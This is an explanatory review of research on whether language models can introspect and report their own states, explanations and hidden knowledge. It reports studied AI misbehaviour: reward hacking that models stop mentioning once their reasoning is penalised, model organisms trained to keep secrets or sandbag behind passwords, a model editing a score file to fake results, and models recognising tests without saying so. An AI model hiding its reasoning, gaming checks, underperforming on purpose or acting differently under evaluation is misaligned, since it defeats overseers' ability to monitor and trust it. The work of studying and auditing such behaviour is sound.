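*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports that above a certain injection strength, the model reliably named the concept but wrote nonsense. A finer search around that strength found no answer that met Lindsey's criteria. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite other work on the same model in which "yes" became more likely in the middle layers and was then suppressed. The null result may therefore apply to what Llama writes but not to what its activations contain.

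### Noticing something without knowing what

Other models also name the wrong word, as Gemma does. Macar and colleagues describe a replication in which open models detected that something was unusual but often made up what it was. Their most common wrong guess was "apple". In Lindsey's experiments, a version of Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals sometimes claimed to detect thoughts on control trials, and it named "apple" and "elephant" most often. A model with no information about the word seems to give the kind of word it produces by default.

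Detection and naming also depend on different parts of Gemma. Detection worked best when Macar and colleagues injected the concept vector in the middle layers. To test naming separately, they started Gemma's answer with a statement that it had detected a thought and let it fill in the concept. The later the layer they injected into, the better Gemma named the concept. A "bread" vector added near the end of a model pushes it directly to write "bread", so correct naming is weak evidence of introspection. Detection is better evidence, but the person asking may learn from it only that something is odd.

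Models may be able to say how strong an injection is. The first version of *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) reported that Llama 3.1 8B could sort injections into four levels of strength with up to 70 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 25 percent. The model's ability to detect injections collapsed when the question was reworded. It could be rating strength from the overall size of the disturbance, without access to the content of the injection.

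Ratings and yes-or-no answers also depend on the prompt. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues included a poetic text about attention, Qwen gave "yes" a probability of 47 percent without any injection, and injecting a concept lowered that probability. A single self-report is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the model answers the same prompt when nothing is injected.

### Labels that the text gives away

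Some studies test self-reports without injecting anything. In neurofeedback experiments, people watch a display of their own physiological signals. Ji-An and colleagues adapted this idea to language models in 2025. They labelled sentences high or low according to how far the model's activation for each one pointed in a chosen direction. They then put many labelled sentences in a prompt and had the model label a new one. Its accuracy was well above chance, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its own activations.

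Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (*Can LLMs Introspect?*, 2026) tested whether models needed their activations to predict labels based on a direction in those activations. In one version, the direction came from a probe for whether a sentence describes something unethical, such as telling a crying baby that you hate her. A model could guess those labels from the meaning of the sentences. The researchers then shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe, so that it still gave a direction in the activations, but one no longer linked to what the sentences meant. The models' accuracy dropped almost to what they would have got by always giving the more common label.

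Another version used the direction along which the activations varied most. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words' initial representations, before the model had processed them together. With the same number of examples, the classifier matched or beat the model.

They found the same problem in a test of whether models can report a conflict between a fact they have learned and a false claim in the prompt. They took labels for the strength of each side from the activations. Llama 3 70B, given examples in the prompt, predicted these labels with 46 and 54 percent accuracy. A classifier that saw only the initial representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", got 50 and 55 percent.

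These controls show that success in the tests didn't require privileged access, though a model could still have used it. The shuffled labels are also a demanding test because they define an arbitrary direction. If a model can put only a small part of its activations into words, as the J-space experiments suggest, such a direction would mostly fall outside that part.

### What would settle the dispute

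Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection. One is privileged access, and they accept that concept injection satisfies it by design. The other is second-order computation, which means that the report has to come from a representation about the model's own representations. Ordinary processing, such as using activations to judge the mood of a film review, doesn't meet this second condition and isn't called introspection.

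Lindsey's trials were either normal or injected, so "something changed my activations" and "my state is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt's wording pushed the model towards a concept without directly changing its activations. Four open models often reported these as injections too, even when instructed to distinguish the two. They seem to have been reporting that something was unusual without identifying its source.

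This is a good objection to the claim that the models recognise an intervention as such, but it is less damaging to Lindsey's own account than it sounds. Lindsey requires a report to be accurate, to depend on the state it describes, and to draw on internal information rather than the model's own output. A fourth requirement, that the model internally represent having the thought, is close to Singh and colleagues' second condition, but Lindsey says the experiments give only indirect evidence for it and suggests anomaly detection as a possible mechanism. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues likewise claim only that models can report interventions.

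Singh and colleagues would not accept even a perfect score on their three-way test as proof that a model monitors its activations. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever an activation grew too large could detect injections without monitoring anything in their sense. They want experiments in which the two explanations predict different answers, and evidence of a separate monitoring process inside the model. Lindsey also leaves finding the internal representation directly to future work, so the two sides largely agree on what evidence would be decisive. The circuit in Gemma is a first step, but its gates seem to signal that something was disturbed more than they describe a particular thought.

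In the most thorough review so far, *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reran the existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested explanations that don't involve introspection. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of what looks like introspection. The results don't settle the matter for Claude, because outsiders can't test the most plausible candidates for introspection. Shiller puts the burden on researchers with access to show that their models are different. They could start by running Singh and colleagues' misleading prompts on Claude, along with control questions compared by score.

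### Injected and natural states

Even a model that detected every injection might be unable to report its ordinary states. Models never encounter injections in training, as Lindsey points out, and a concept vector may carry meanings other than the intended one. Random vectors are harder to detect than concept vectors. Opus 4.1 detected none until they were as large as a strength-8 injection, and then it detected 9 in 100. So the reports depend on more than the size of the disturbance.

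The injected vectors partly overlap with the model's natural activity. When Lindsey told models to think about aquariums while copying an unrelated sentence, their activations moved towards the "aquariums" vector. Gurnee and colleagues later found that Sonnet 4.5's reports of an injected concept depended mostly on the part of its vector that lies in J-space, which the model also uses in ordinary thinking.

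A different experiment provides the best evidence that models consult their earlier activations in a more ordinary situation. Lindsey asked a model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but replaced its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. If Lindsey had injected the "bread" vector while the model was reading the sentence, the model more often said that it had meant the word, and made up a reason. Injecting the vector after the reply did not have this effect. Users sometimes write part of a model's reply themselves to get around its safeguards, so a check like this could be useful. The injection worked best at a different layer than in the experiments on detecting injected thoughts, which suggests a separate mechanism.

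If a model detects a planted thought by noticing that it doesn't fit the context, this ability is poorly suited to finding the biases and goals that an overseer most wants to know about. A sudden thought about bread is out of place in a conversation about neural networks, but a bias or goal built in by training would be present all the time and might not seem unusual to the model.

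## Whether a model can say how and why it decides

A bias built in by training may never seem unusual to a model, but the model could still describe it correctly when asked to explain a decision. Checking the explanation requires knowing how the model made the decision. Researchers can sometimes find this out by tracing the computation inside the model. They can also work out what drives its decisions by changing the facts it is given and seeing how its choices change.

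### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59. They split its activations into simpler features and mapped which features contributed to others and to the answer. The model used two parallel paths. One estimated the sum, as features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 contributed to a feature for totals near 92. The other found the last digit, 5, using a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Together, the estimate and the last digit give 95.

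When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers had found the model using a different one. The explanation is partly true, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9. The carrying seems to be invented, although the researchers' maps show only part of the computation and could have left it out.

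The researchers trace the mismatch to training. A model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learns to add through whatever changes to its weights produce right answers, so the two abilities can develop separately. One reading of Gurnee and colleagues' failed swaps of number words is that models also do small sums outside the J-space. If so, the steps would be hard to report regardless of how the model learned to explain addition.

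In another test, Haiku's explanation agreed with its computation. The researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked for one other symptom to check. Haiku chose visual disturbances and explained that her symptoms suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia had been active before it answered. When the researchers suppressed them, its most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits a different diagnosis.

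But any medical textbook would supply the same explanation, so Haiku may have given it without drawing on its own earlier computation. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) therefore requires a self-report to be both accurate and grounded, which means that the report arises from the process it describes. Haiku's account of the diagnosis is accurate, but nobody has shown that it is grounded.

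### Preferences that nobody could guess

One way to keep textbook knowledge out of the answer is to give a model preferences at random. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, assigned 100 characters one kind of choice each. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos. The options differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each. The character always picked the option with the higher total:

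total = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Each w is a weight and each x is an attribute, rescaled so all five are comparable. Suppose only two attributes mattered, with weights of −80 for ceiling height and 20 for floor area. A condo with the highest ceilings and the largest floor area would score −60. One with the lowest ceilings and a medium floor area would score 10, so Macbeth would choose it.

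The researchers fine-tuned two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each character. The training data never included the weights. The models then made 50 new choices per character, and the researchers used these to estimate the weights the models were applying. The estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model to imagine making the same kind of choice and to report only how heavily it weighed each attribute. Because the model couldn't see its earlier choices, it couldn't infer its preferences from them. The table gives the correlation between the reported weights and the weights that guided the models' choices.

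| Weights being reported | Model giving the report | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Random | Trained on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Random | Also trained to report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| The model's own | Trained on choices | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The model's own | Also trained to report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models had not learned the preferences, and their near-zero scores show that common sense helped little. A correlation of 0.54 is still modest, since the reports account for about 29 percent of the variation in the weights (0.54²). Some of the shortfall may come from noise in estimating five weights from 50 choices.

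Training the models to report the correct weights for half the characters made their reports more accurate for the other half, and for new characters whose preferences nobody had set, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. Plunkett and colleagues take this as evidence that the training improves self-description more generally. The result for new characters is weaker than the one for random weights, because a model's idea of what Jean Valjean likes comes largely from common sense, which could also produce a matching report.

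### Recalling a fact about oneself

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices may also have taught the models to describe his preferences without introspecting.

The same explanation could apply to an earlier experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, which inspired this one. They fine-tuned models on examples of broad tendencies, such as seeking or avoiding risk. The models could then describe them with some accuracy, even though nothing in the conversation revealed them. Training on risky choices may also have taught the model that it is risk-seeking, which it then recalled like any other stored fact. Such a report can be accurate and useful, but if later training changed the model's choices but not the stored description, the report would become false and the model would have no way to detect the error.

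In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether models have information about themselves that other models can't work out. They trained models to predict their own answers without writing them out, and each model predicted its own answers better than other models could. This looks like privileged access, but a model can succeed by computing its answer internally and reporting the part it was asked about, which requires no knowledge of why it would give that answer. Song, Hu and Mahowald later found that, for judgments about grammar, the apparent advantage of self-prediction came largely from how similar the predicting model was to the model being predicted.

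### When deciding and reporting share a mechanism

Atkinson and colleagues propose looking inside the model to distinguish a grounded report from a recalled description. If the model stores a preference once and uses it both to choose and to report, choosing and reporting should depend on the same components. If the model has learned a separate description of itself, the two tasks should depend on different components.

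They repeated the experiment with random weights on Qwen3 models, training small sets of added weights called adapters. After 1,000 steps of training, the largest model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated at only about 0.25 with its choices. By step 3,000, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report anything. Smaller models learned to choose about as well but did not learn to report accurately. Two of them ended up with reports that correlated negatively with their choices, which nobody has explained.

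The researchers removed the adapters from successive layers to find where the model stored its preferences. In the version that reported accurately, the preferences were five or six layers earlier. This may be because a preference has to be available before the layers that put things into words. In a 40-layer model that normally reported badly, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made the reports much more accurate, while training only later layers did not.

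To measure how much the two tasks share, the researchers estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing, then how much it contributed to reporting. This gives two lists of scores, a and b, which they compared by their cosine:

similarity = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

Suppose an adapter had three parts, which contributed 3, 1 and 0 to choosing. If they contributed 2, 1 and 0 to reporting, the similarity would be 0.99. If they contributed 0, 1 and 3 to reporting, it would be 0.10.

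The researchers made 32 pairs of adapters. Both adapters in a pair learned the same new character's preferences from the same data, but one was built on the model from step 1,000 and the other on the model from step 3,000. Average similarity was 0.08 for the models that reported inaccurately and 0.34 for those that reported accurately. The researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of an adapter's effect. This second test provides causal evidence of a shared mechanism, which the similarity scores alone don't.

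This test is attractive because people can apply it without understanding the report or knowing whether it is true. So far it works only on groups of models, because the scores of accurate and inaccurate models overlap. Also, every accurate model was built on the later version and every inaccurate one on the earlier version, so the extra training could have raised the similarity for reasons unrelated to accuracy. A comparison across 100 characters within the earlier version avoids this problem, but it found a correlation between similarity and accuracy of only 0.20, with a confidence interval that barely excludes zero.

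Singh and colleagues require the model to represent its own representations, so even a mechanism shared by the choice and the report would not meet their standard. One stored preference could influence both without the model representing anything about how it chooses. This may not matter much to an overseer, since the report would still change when the preference did.

Letting the largest Qwen3 model reason before answering also helped. Its reports were then fairly accurate even early in training, when the reports it gave without reasoning were poor. It may have worked through some imagined choices and inferred the preference from them. The researchers tested the effect of reasoning on only one training run.

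### Hints that go unmentioned

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, and it often reads like an account of how they decided. Researchers test whether that account is accurate by planting a hint in a question, such as a remark that a professor favours one of the options. If the model follows the hint, they check whether its chain of thought mentions it.

Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that features of a prompt could sway a model's answer without appearing in the model's justification for it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested models trained to reason. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched its answer to match a hint, it mentioned using the hint in its reasoning about one time in four, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026). *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) puts the rate for reasoning models at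 less than 20 percent.

The Anthropic team that traced Haiku's addition saw this happen in the model's internal features. They asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku can't calculate that cosine directly. It wrote 0.8, and the map of its features showed that it had got this by dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, its reasoning arrived at those instead. On a similar problem that needed the square root of 0.64, which Haiku can work out, the suggested answer made no difference.

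Newer models mention hints more often, at least in their reasoning. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, collected 10,506 cases in which 12 open models followed a misleading hint. In 55.4 percent, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer. In 11.8 percent, they appeared in neither. Someone who saw only the answer would therefore have found any trace of the hint in about a third of cases. The share of cases with such words only in the reasoning varied widely between models. It was 94.7 percent for Step-3.5-Flash and 19.6 percent for Qwen3.5-27B.

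These figures probably overstate how often the reasoning acknowledges hints. A keyword search counts a model that writes "the professor says B, but I should check" as having acknowledged the hint, even if it then invents another reason for choosing B. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reports that GPT-OSS-120B mentioned hints in 93 percent of its reasoning and none of its answers, treats its keyword counts as only indicative. The newer figures therefore can't be compared directly with the one in four for Claude.

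*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites two critiques of the test itself. One is that the results depend on which classifier grades the reasoning, and the other is that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint works as a slight bias that builds up over many sentences, which would leave no single hidden step for the model to mention. The test also covers only one kind of influence, a planted hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes unfaithful reasoning that occurs without one, where a model may answer yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?", with an argument for each.

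Models sometimes fail to report a reason that is written in their own chain of thought. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted a reason into a model's chain of thought, such as that it should avoid naming Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. The inserted text affected what the models wrote, but they did not acknowledge it. They could have read the reason without any access to their activations, so better introspection alone would not fix this failure.

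### What happens when training punishes the reasoning

Written reasoning is still useful for catching misbehaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one model to watch another for reward hacking, exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Naru News reports that, for one trick, a monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60 percent of cases, while one that also read its reasoning caught 95 percent. But when the researchers penalised a model for writing about cheating, it kept cheating and stopped writing about it.

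Google later did something similar by accident. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, analyses a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any model that Google released. The share of the model's reward hacks that went unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2 percent at the start of the run to 36.4 percent by the end.

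Words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent. If those signs track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Someone reading the reasoning could still have found the other 80. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning from the training process, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, so pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in hacking-related words.

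A company can avoid this mistake, but a model's written reasoning may become less informative anyway. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how much models can do without written reasoning, which tends to increase with better pretraining, and how well they can control what they write in it, which can increase with reinforcement learning. The researchers call these measures imperfect proxies, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

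### Contents, dispositions and causes

The evidence is strongest for models' reports of what they are currently representing. When researchers changed the represented content, the report changed too, as when Gurnee and colleagues replaced soccer with rugby. This shows that the report depends on the content, which accuracy alone could not show.

There is good evidence that models can accurately report dispositions, such as a taste for risk or for low ceilings, but little evidence that the reports come from the dispositions themselves. Random weights rule out a lucky guess, and the shared components in Qwen3 are a promising sign that at least some reports come from the preference itself. But researchers had just trained in these preferences and could check them against thousands of choices. Nobody knows whether the results carry over to a disposition that a model picked up by accident and rarely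 acts on.

A model's explanations of why it gave a particular answer are the least reliable of its self-reports. The accurate ones tend to cite reasons that a well-informed outsider would also have given, and explanations often leave out influences that an outsider would not suspect. An explanation can still suggest what to test. If a model's explanation for rejecting a loan application is the applicant's income, someone can change the income and rerun the model to see whether the decision changes.

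## What models withhold, and what gets it out

A model can leave something out of its account of itself because it has no way to state it or because training taught it not to. The two cases can look the same from the outside, as when Gemma told simulated users that it had no access to their personal data. To study the second case, researchers build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw or secret. Since the researchers know what the model withholds, they can count how often each method reveals it.

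### Three kinds of secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep three kinds of secret. One model, based on Gemma 2 9B, gives hints about a secret word such as "gold" but refuses to say it. Another, based on Llama 3.3 70B, receives an encoded instruction with each request, such as to answer in the style of a telegram, and follows the instruction without disclosing it. A third, also based on Gemma, answers as if the user were a woman (or, in a second version, a man). The first version gives the figure for women when asked how much iron the user needs, but replies that it can't tell when asked for the user's gender.

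On tasks that required the secret, these models did about as well as the original models given the secret in the prompt, so they had clearly learned their secrets and could use them.

A smaller model acted as the auditor. The researchers told it what kind of secret to look for, and it read one exchange with the secret-keeping model and guessed the secret. In some trials it also received the output of a tool that reads the model's internals, such as the logit lens or a sparse autoencoder. In others it received text that the researchers had obtained from the model in unusual ways. The two most successful were writing the beginning of the model's answer for it and having the model write the user's next message instead of its own. The second may work because training taught the model to keep its secret only when it writes as the assistant.

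The table gives the auditor's average score with the best method of each type. For the word and the gender, the score is the percentage of correct guesses. For the instruction, it is a similarity rating out of 100 for the closest of five guesses. Random guesses about gender would score 50.

| Secret | Ordinary request: exchange only | Ordinary request: with internals | Direct question: exchange only | Direct question: with internals | Direct question: other text-only methods |
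|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 42.1 | 85.1 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 7.2 |
| Instruction | 23.7 | 48.8 | 13.4 | 52.2 | 96.8 |
| User's gender | 51.8 | 85.4 | 50.5 | 87.0 | 97.7 |

Text-only methods did best on direct questions in all three settings. Having the model write the user's message was the best method for every secret, but the best tool for reading internals was different each time. An auditor who didn't know what kind of secret to expect wouldn't know which of those tools to trust.

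Every method nearly failed when the auditor had to find the secret word from a direct question. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model needs "gold" in its activations to write a hint about gold, but can refuse a demand for the word without retrieving it, because it only needs to recognise the demand. Reading the model's internals while it gave hints in response to ordinary requests doubled the auditor's success, which supports this explanation. Finding nothing during a refusal is therefore weak evidence that the model has no secret. An auditor would do better to read the activations while the model is doing something that requires the secret.

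Text-only methods failed on the word partly because training had strongly suppressed that English token. The success rate rose notably when the researchers asked for the word in another language.

An earlier draft of the paper overstated how well the tools could read the secret word. The researchers had trained the model without any unrelated conversation, which biased its activations towards the secret whatever the model was doing. They corrected this by mixing in ten times as much ordinary chat. Other model organisms may have the same problem, because narrow training can leave traces much easier to read than anything in a normal model.

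### Facts that developers train models to hide

Some companies have already trained models to withhold information, so researchers can test elicitation methods on secrets they didn't create. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies Chinese developers' open models, which censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. Qwen3 models often make false statements about these topics but occasionally answer correctly, so they must have learned at least some of the facts.

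The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 generate 960 questions and picked 90 that Qwen3 32B often got wrong. They collected more than 1,500 facts that good answers could include, taking them from an uncensored model and having another model check them. They asked each question ten times and counted a fact as found if the answers stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it.

A smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, gave 26 percent of the facts under ordinary questioning. After fine-tuning on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored topics, it gave 73 percent. The training couldn't have taught the model these facts, so they were presumably in its weights already. Ordinary questioning therefore reached at most about 36 percent (26 / 73) of what the model could be trained to say. This is one of the clearest measurements of withholding in a model that wasn't built for the experiment,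 although it covers only questions chosen because the answers were bad.

Two text-only methods also worked well: putting examples of truthful answers to other questions in the prompt, and having the model continue a plain document instead of replying in a chat. Both also made three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, more truthful. But examples of unrelated chat helped too, as did fine-tuning on an ordinary chat dataset. Casademunt and colleagues suspect that some of their best methods work more by disrupting the censorship than by encouraging honesty.

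The methods ranked differently here than they had on the trained secrets. Having the model write the user's message had worked best on all three of those secrets, but it made the Qwen3 models less honest than they were under ordinary questioning. Sparse autoencoders did not clearly help find the facts.

Questioning also worked well for catching false answers. When the researchers showed a censored model its own answer as if another model had written it, and asked whether it was accurate, the model judged it almost as well as an uncensored model did. Linear probes trained on unrelated statements did about as well as this questioning on the smaller model and worse on the larger one. But when the researchers asked the smaller model directly whether it had said anything inaccurate, it said yes more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

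### Hidden behaviours

An auditor of a real model may not know what kind of secret to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test built from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The team implanted each behaviour in some models with example conversations and in others with documents that described it. They then trained all the models not to confess, using a milder method for half and a stricter one for the rest.

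An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. Giving it the unusual text-only methods made no difference by itself. When a second model generated a wide range of prompts for those methods, success rose to between 52 and 58 percent, higher than with any tool that reads or changes a model's internals.

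Results for individual models varied widely around these averages. On models trained on documents and with the milder method against confessing, tools that use internals raised the agent's success rate from 40 to 47 percent on average. On models trained with the stricter method, the same tools made the agent slightly worse than chat alone. The hardest models were trained on example conversations and with the stricter method. On these, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than about 2 points.

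Part of the problem was that the agent used its tools badly. In two thirds of its investigations with one of the text-only methods, it never called the tool. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features about the format of programming problems but failed to guess that the model was writing code just to pass the tests. Steering models towards honesty cut success to 22 percent, because the steered models often admitted to misbehaviour they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads. These results therefore measure how well one fairly small model can use the tools, and a better investigator could get more from them.

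Text-only audits may also do well because the text many model organisms write reveals their planted bias. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), these audits succeeded more often on models whose chains of thought visibly used the bias (correlation 0.79). They would probably succeed less often on a model that had learned to keep its bias out of its reasoning.

Reading internals did better in a test where the task was to find a model's motive. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and to hide this. The model had dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and an auditing agent had to find the motive behind them. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents without access to the training data succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with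 natural language autoencoders, which use a second model to describe activations in words. Without them, agents succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other tools for reading internals.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the tool mostly helped the agents connect a habit to its cause and did not significantly increase the number of habits they found. This may partly explain the difference from AuditBench, where the agent had to identify a behaviour that the right prompt could bring out.

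In a test of the J-lens on an earlier model with the same hidden motive, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top words at the start of answers to all kinds of questions, even "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared in a normal model. This secret seems to have been active all the time, unlike the word "gold" during a refusal. Anthropic reports that the J-lens also found "fake" and "secretly" on ordinary coding requests in a model whose training had led it to write sabotaged code.

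But training a model on documents about a topic can leave words related to that topic in its activations without giving it a goal. In the coding model, much of the signal was already present after it was trained on documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat.

### Capabilities behind a password

Models can also withhold a skill. Developers test whether a model can do dangerous things, such as help with a cyberattack, and a low score is reassuring only if it reflects the model's full ability. Researchers can study this problem with password-locked models. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) describes these as models that imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contains a particular password.

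In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered the locked skill without the password, even when the demonstrations covered only part of the subject. If researchers had no demonstrations but could judge the model's answers, reinforcement learning often worked too, though less reliably.

Newer results are less encouraging. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares several methods on two locked Mistral models:

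| Method | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39.2% | 21.5% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2% | 17.8% |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 15.6% | 15.5% |

Putting examples in the prompt worked better here than changing the weights by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning worked better when the researchers had suppressed the skill by circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its own activations on chosen material. In that case, five examples gave 26.8 percent accuracy on the base model, while fine-tuning gave 55 to 58 percent. A tester who doesn't know how a model came to hide a skill would need to try several methods, and even then a low score wouldn't prove that the skill is absent.

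### Recognising a test without saying so

Researchers or developers put all these secrets in the models on purpose. The main example of an unintended secret is evaluation awareness, a model's internal recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the test is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Companies usually measure evaluation awareness by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, which misses any recognition the model doesn't mention.

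*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two models by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5 percent of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5 percent of the time. But the rate of unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5 to 2.3 percent for Opus 4.6. Someone who read only those remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

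The model could evidently report much of this recognition but hadn't been asked to. But the question may have led it to look for signs of a test that it hadn't noticed while working. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked Opus 4.6's activations for recognition while it was answering. They picked 50 random tokens from each response, had a natural language autoencoder describe the activation at each one, and flagged the response if any description mentioned a test.

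On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 percent of responses were flagged as showing that the model recognized it was being tested, though on seven of those ten it never said so. The rate was 16 percent in a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, where it also never mentioned being tested. The rate was 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, and under 1 percent on real conversations with users.

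That last figure matters because a single bad description out of 50 is enough to flag a response. If the tool wrongly mentioned a test for 1 percent of tokens, independently, it would flag about 40 percent of responses (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The low rate on real conversations rules out that many false alarms, at least for similar text. In coding sessions inside Anthropic, the tool flagged 2 of 50, and both were about designing evaluations.

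However, the rates don't measure the share of tests that Claude recognises. In a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the autoencoder detected test awareness less often than Opus 4.6 said it was being tested. The 50 tokens usually did not include the short passage where the model said so, and the autoencoder found no sign of it even in tokens right next to such a passage.

### What confirms the readings

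Because nobody can check these descriptions against what Claude really recognised, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made changes that should raise or lower recognition and checked whether the measured rate changed as expected. Steering the model towards the idea of a test raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away from it lowered the rate. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real use, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone in a lab. The rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

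The J-lens gave similar results when used to score how strongly Opus 4.6's activations pointed towards "fictional" and "simulation". The same steering shifted the score, and it fell on all eleven rewritten evaluations, clearly on eight. It also tended to be higher where the autoencoder had found recognition. Because the two tools work quite differently, this agreement is good evidence that both detect something related to being tested.

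The J-lens also picked up signs of other things Claude did not mention. In the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release, one task asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and the model edited the score file instead. Anthropic reports that "manipulation" appeared in the lens as the model typed the false figures, and "realistic" as it decided to make the edit. Anyone who checked the file could see the edit, so the lens reading is easier to believe, though it was also less necessary for catching the model.

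Detecting from a single response that a model recognizes a test is harder than comparing averages. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained probes on six open models to distinguish test prompts from real users' messages. At the best layer, each probe scored a random test prompt as more test-like than a random user message more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On one test, at least 93.9 percent of each model's responses gave no verbal sign of recognition, and the probe's score hardly predicted which ones did, with a correlation below 0.19.

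The probes may respond to the style of test questions without the model treating them as tests, so this doesn't prove that the models recognise tests without saying so. The low correlation is also unsurprising, because all the prompts in that comparison came from a single test and nearly all the responses scored zero. But steering along the probes' directions made the four models that the researchers tried mention testing more often, so the directions have some connection to what the models say.

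To label each prompt by whether Qwen3.5-27B took it for a test, Donnelly and colleagues trained the model to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it did. They also trained it not to mention testing in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared, using ten probes, 22 scores based on the J-lens, and models trained to answer questions about activations. None of these methods consistently did better than chance.

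This is a strong reason not to use any of these tools to decide whether a model recognised a particular test. I put less weight on it as evidence about suspicion in safety tests, because of where the symbol appeared.

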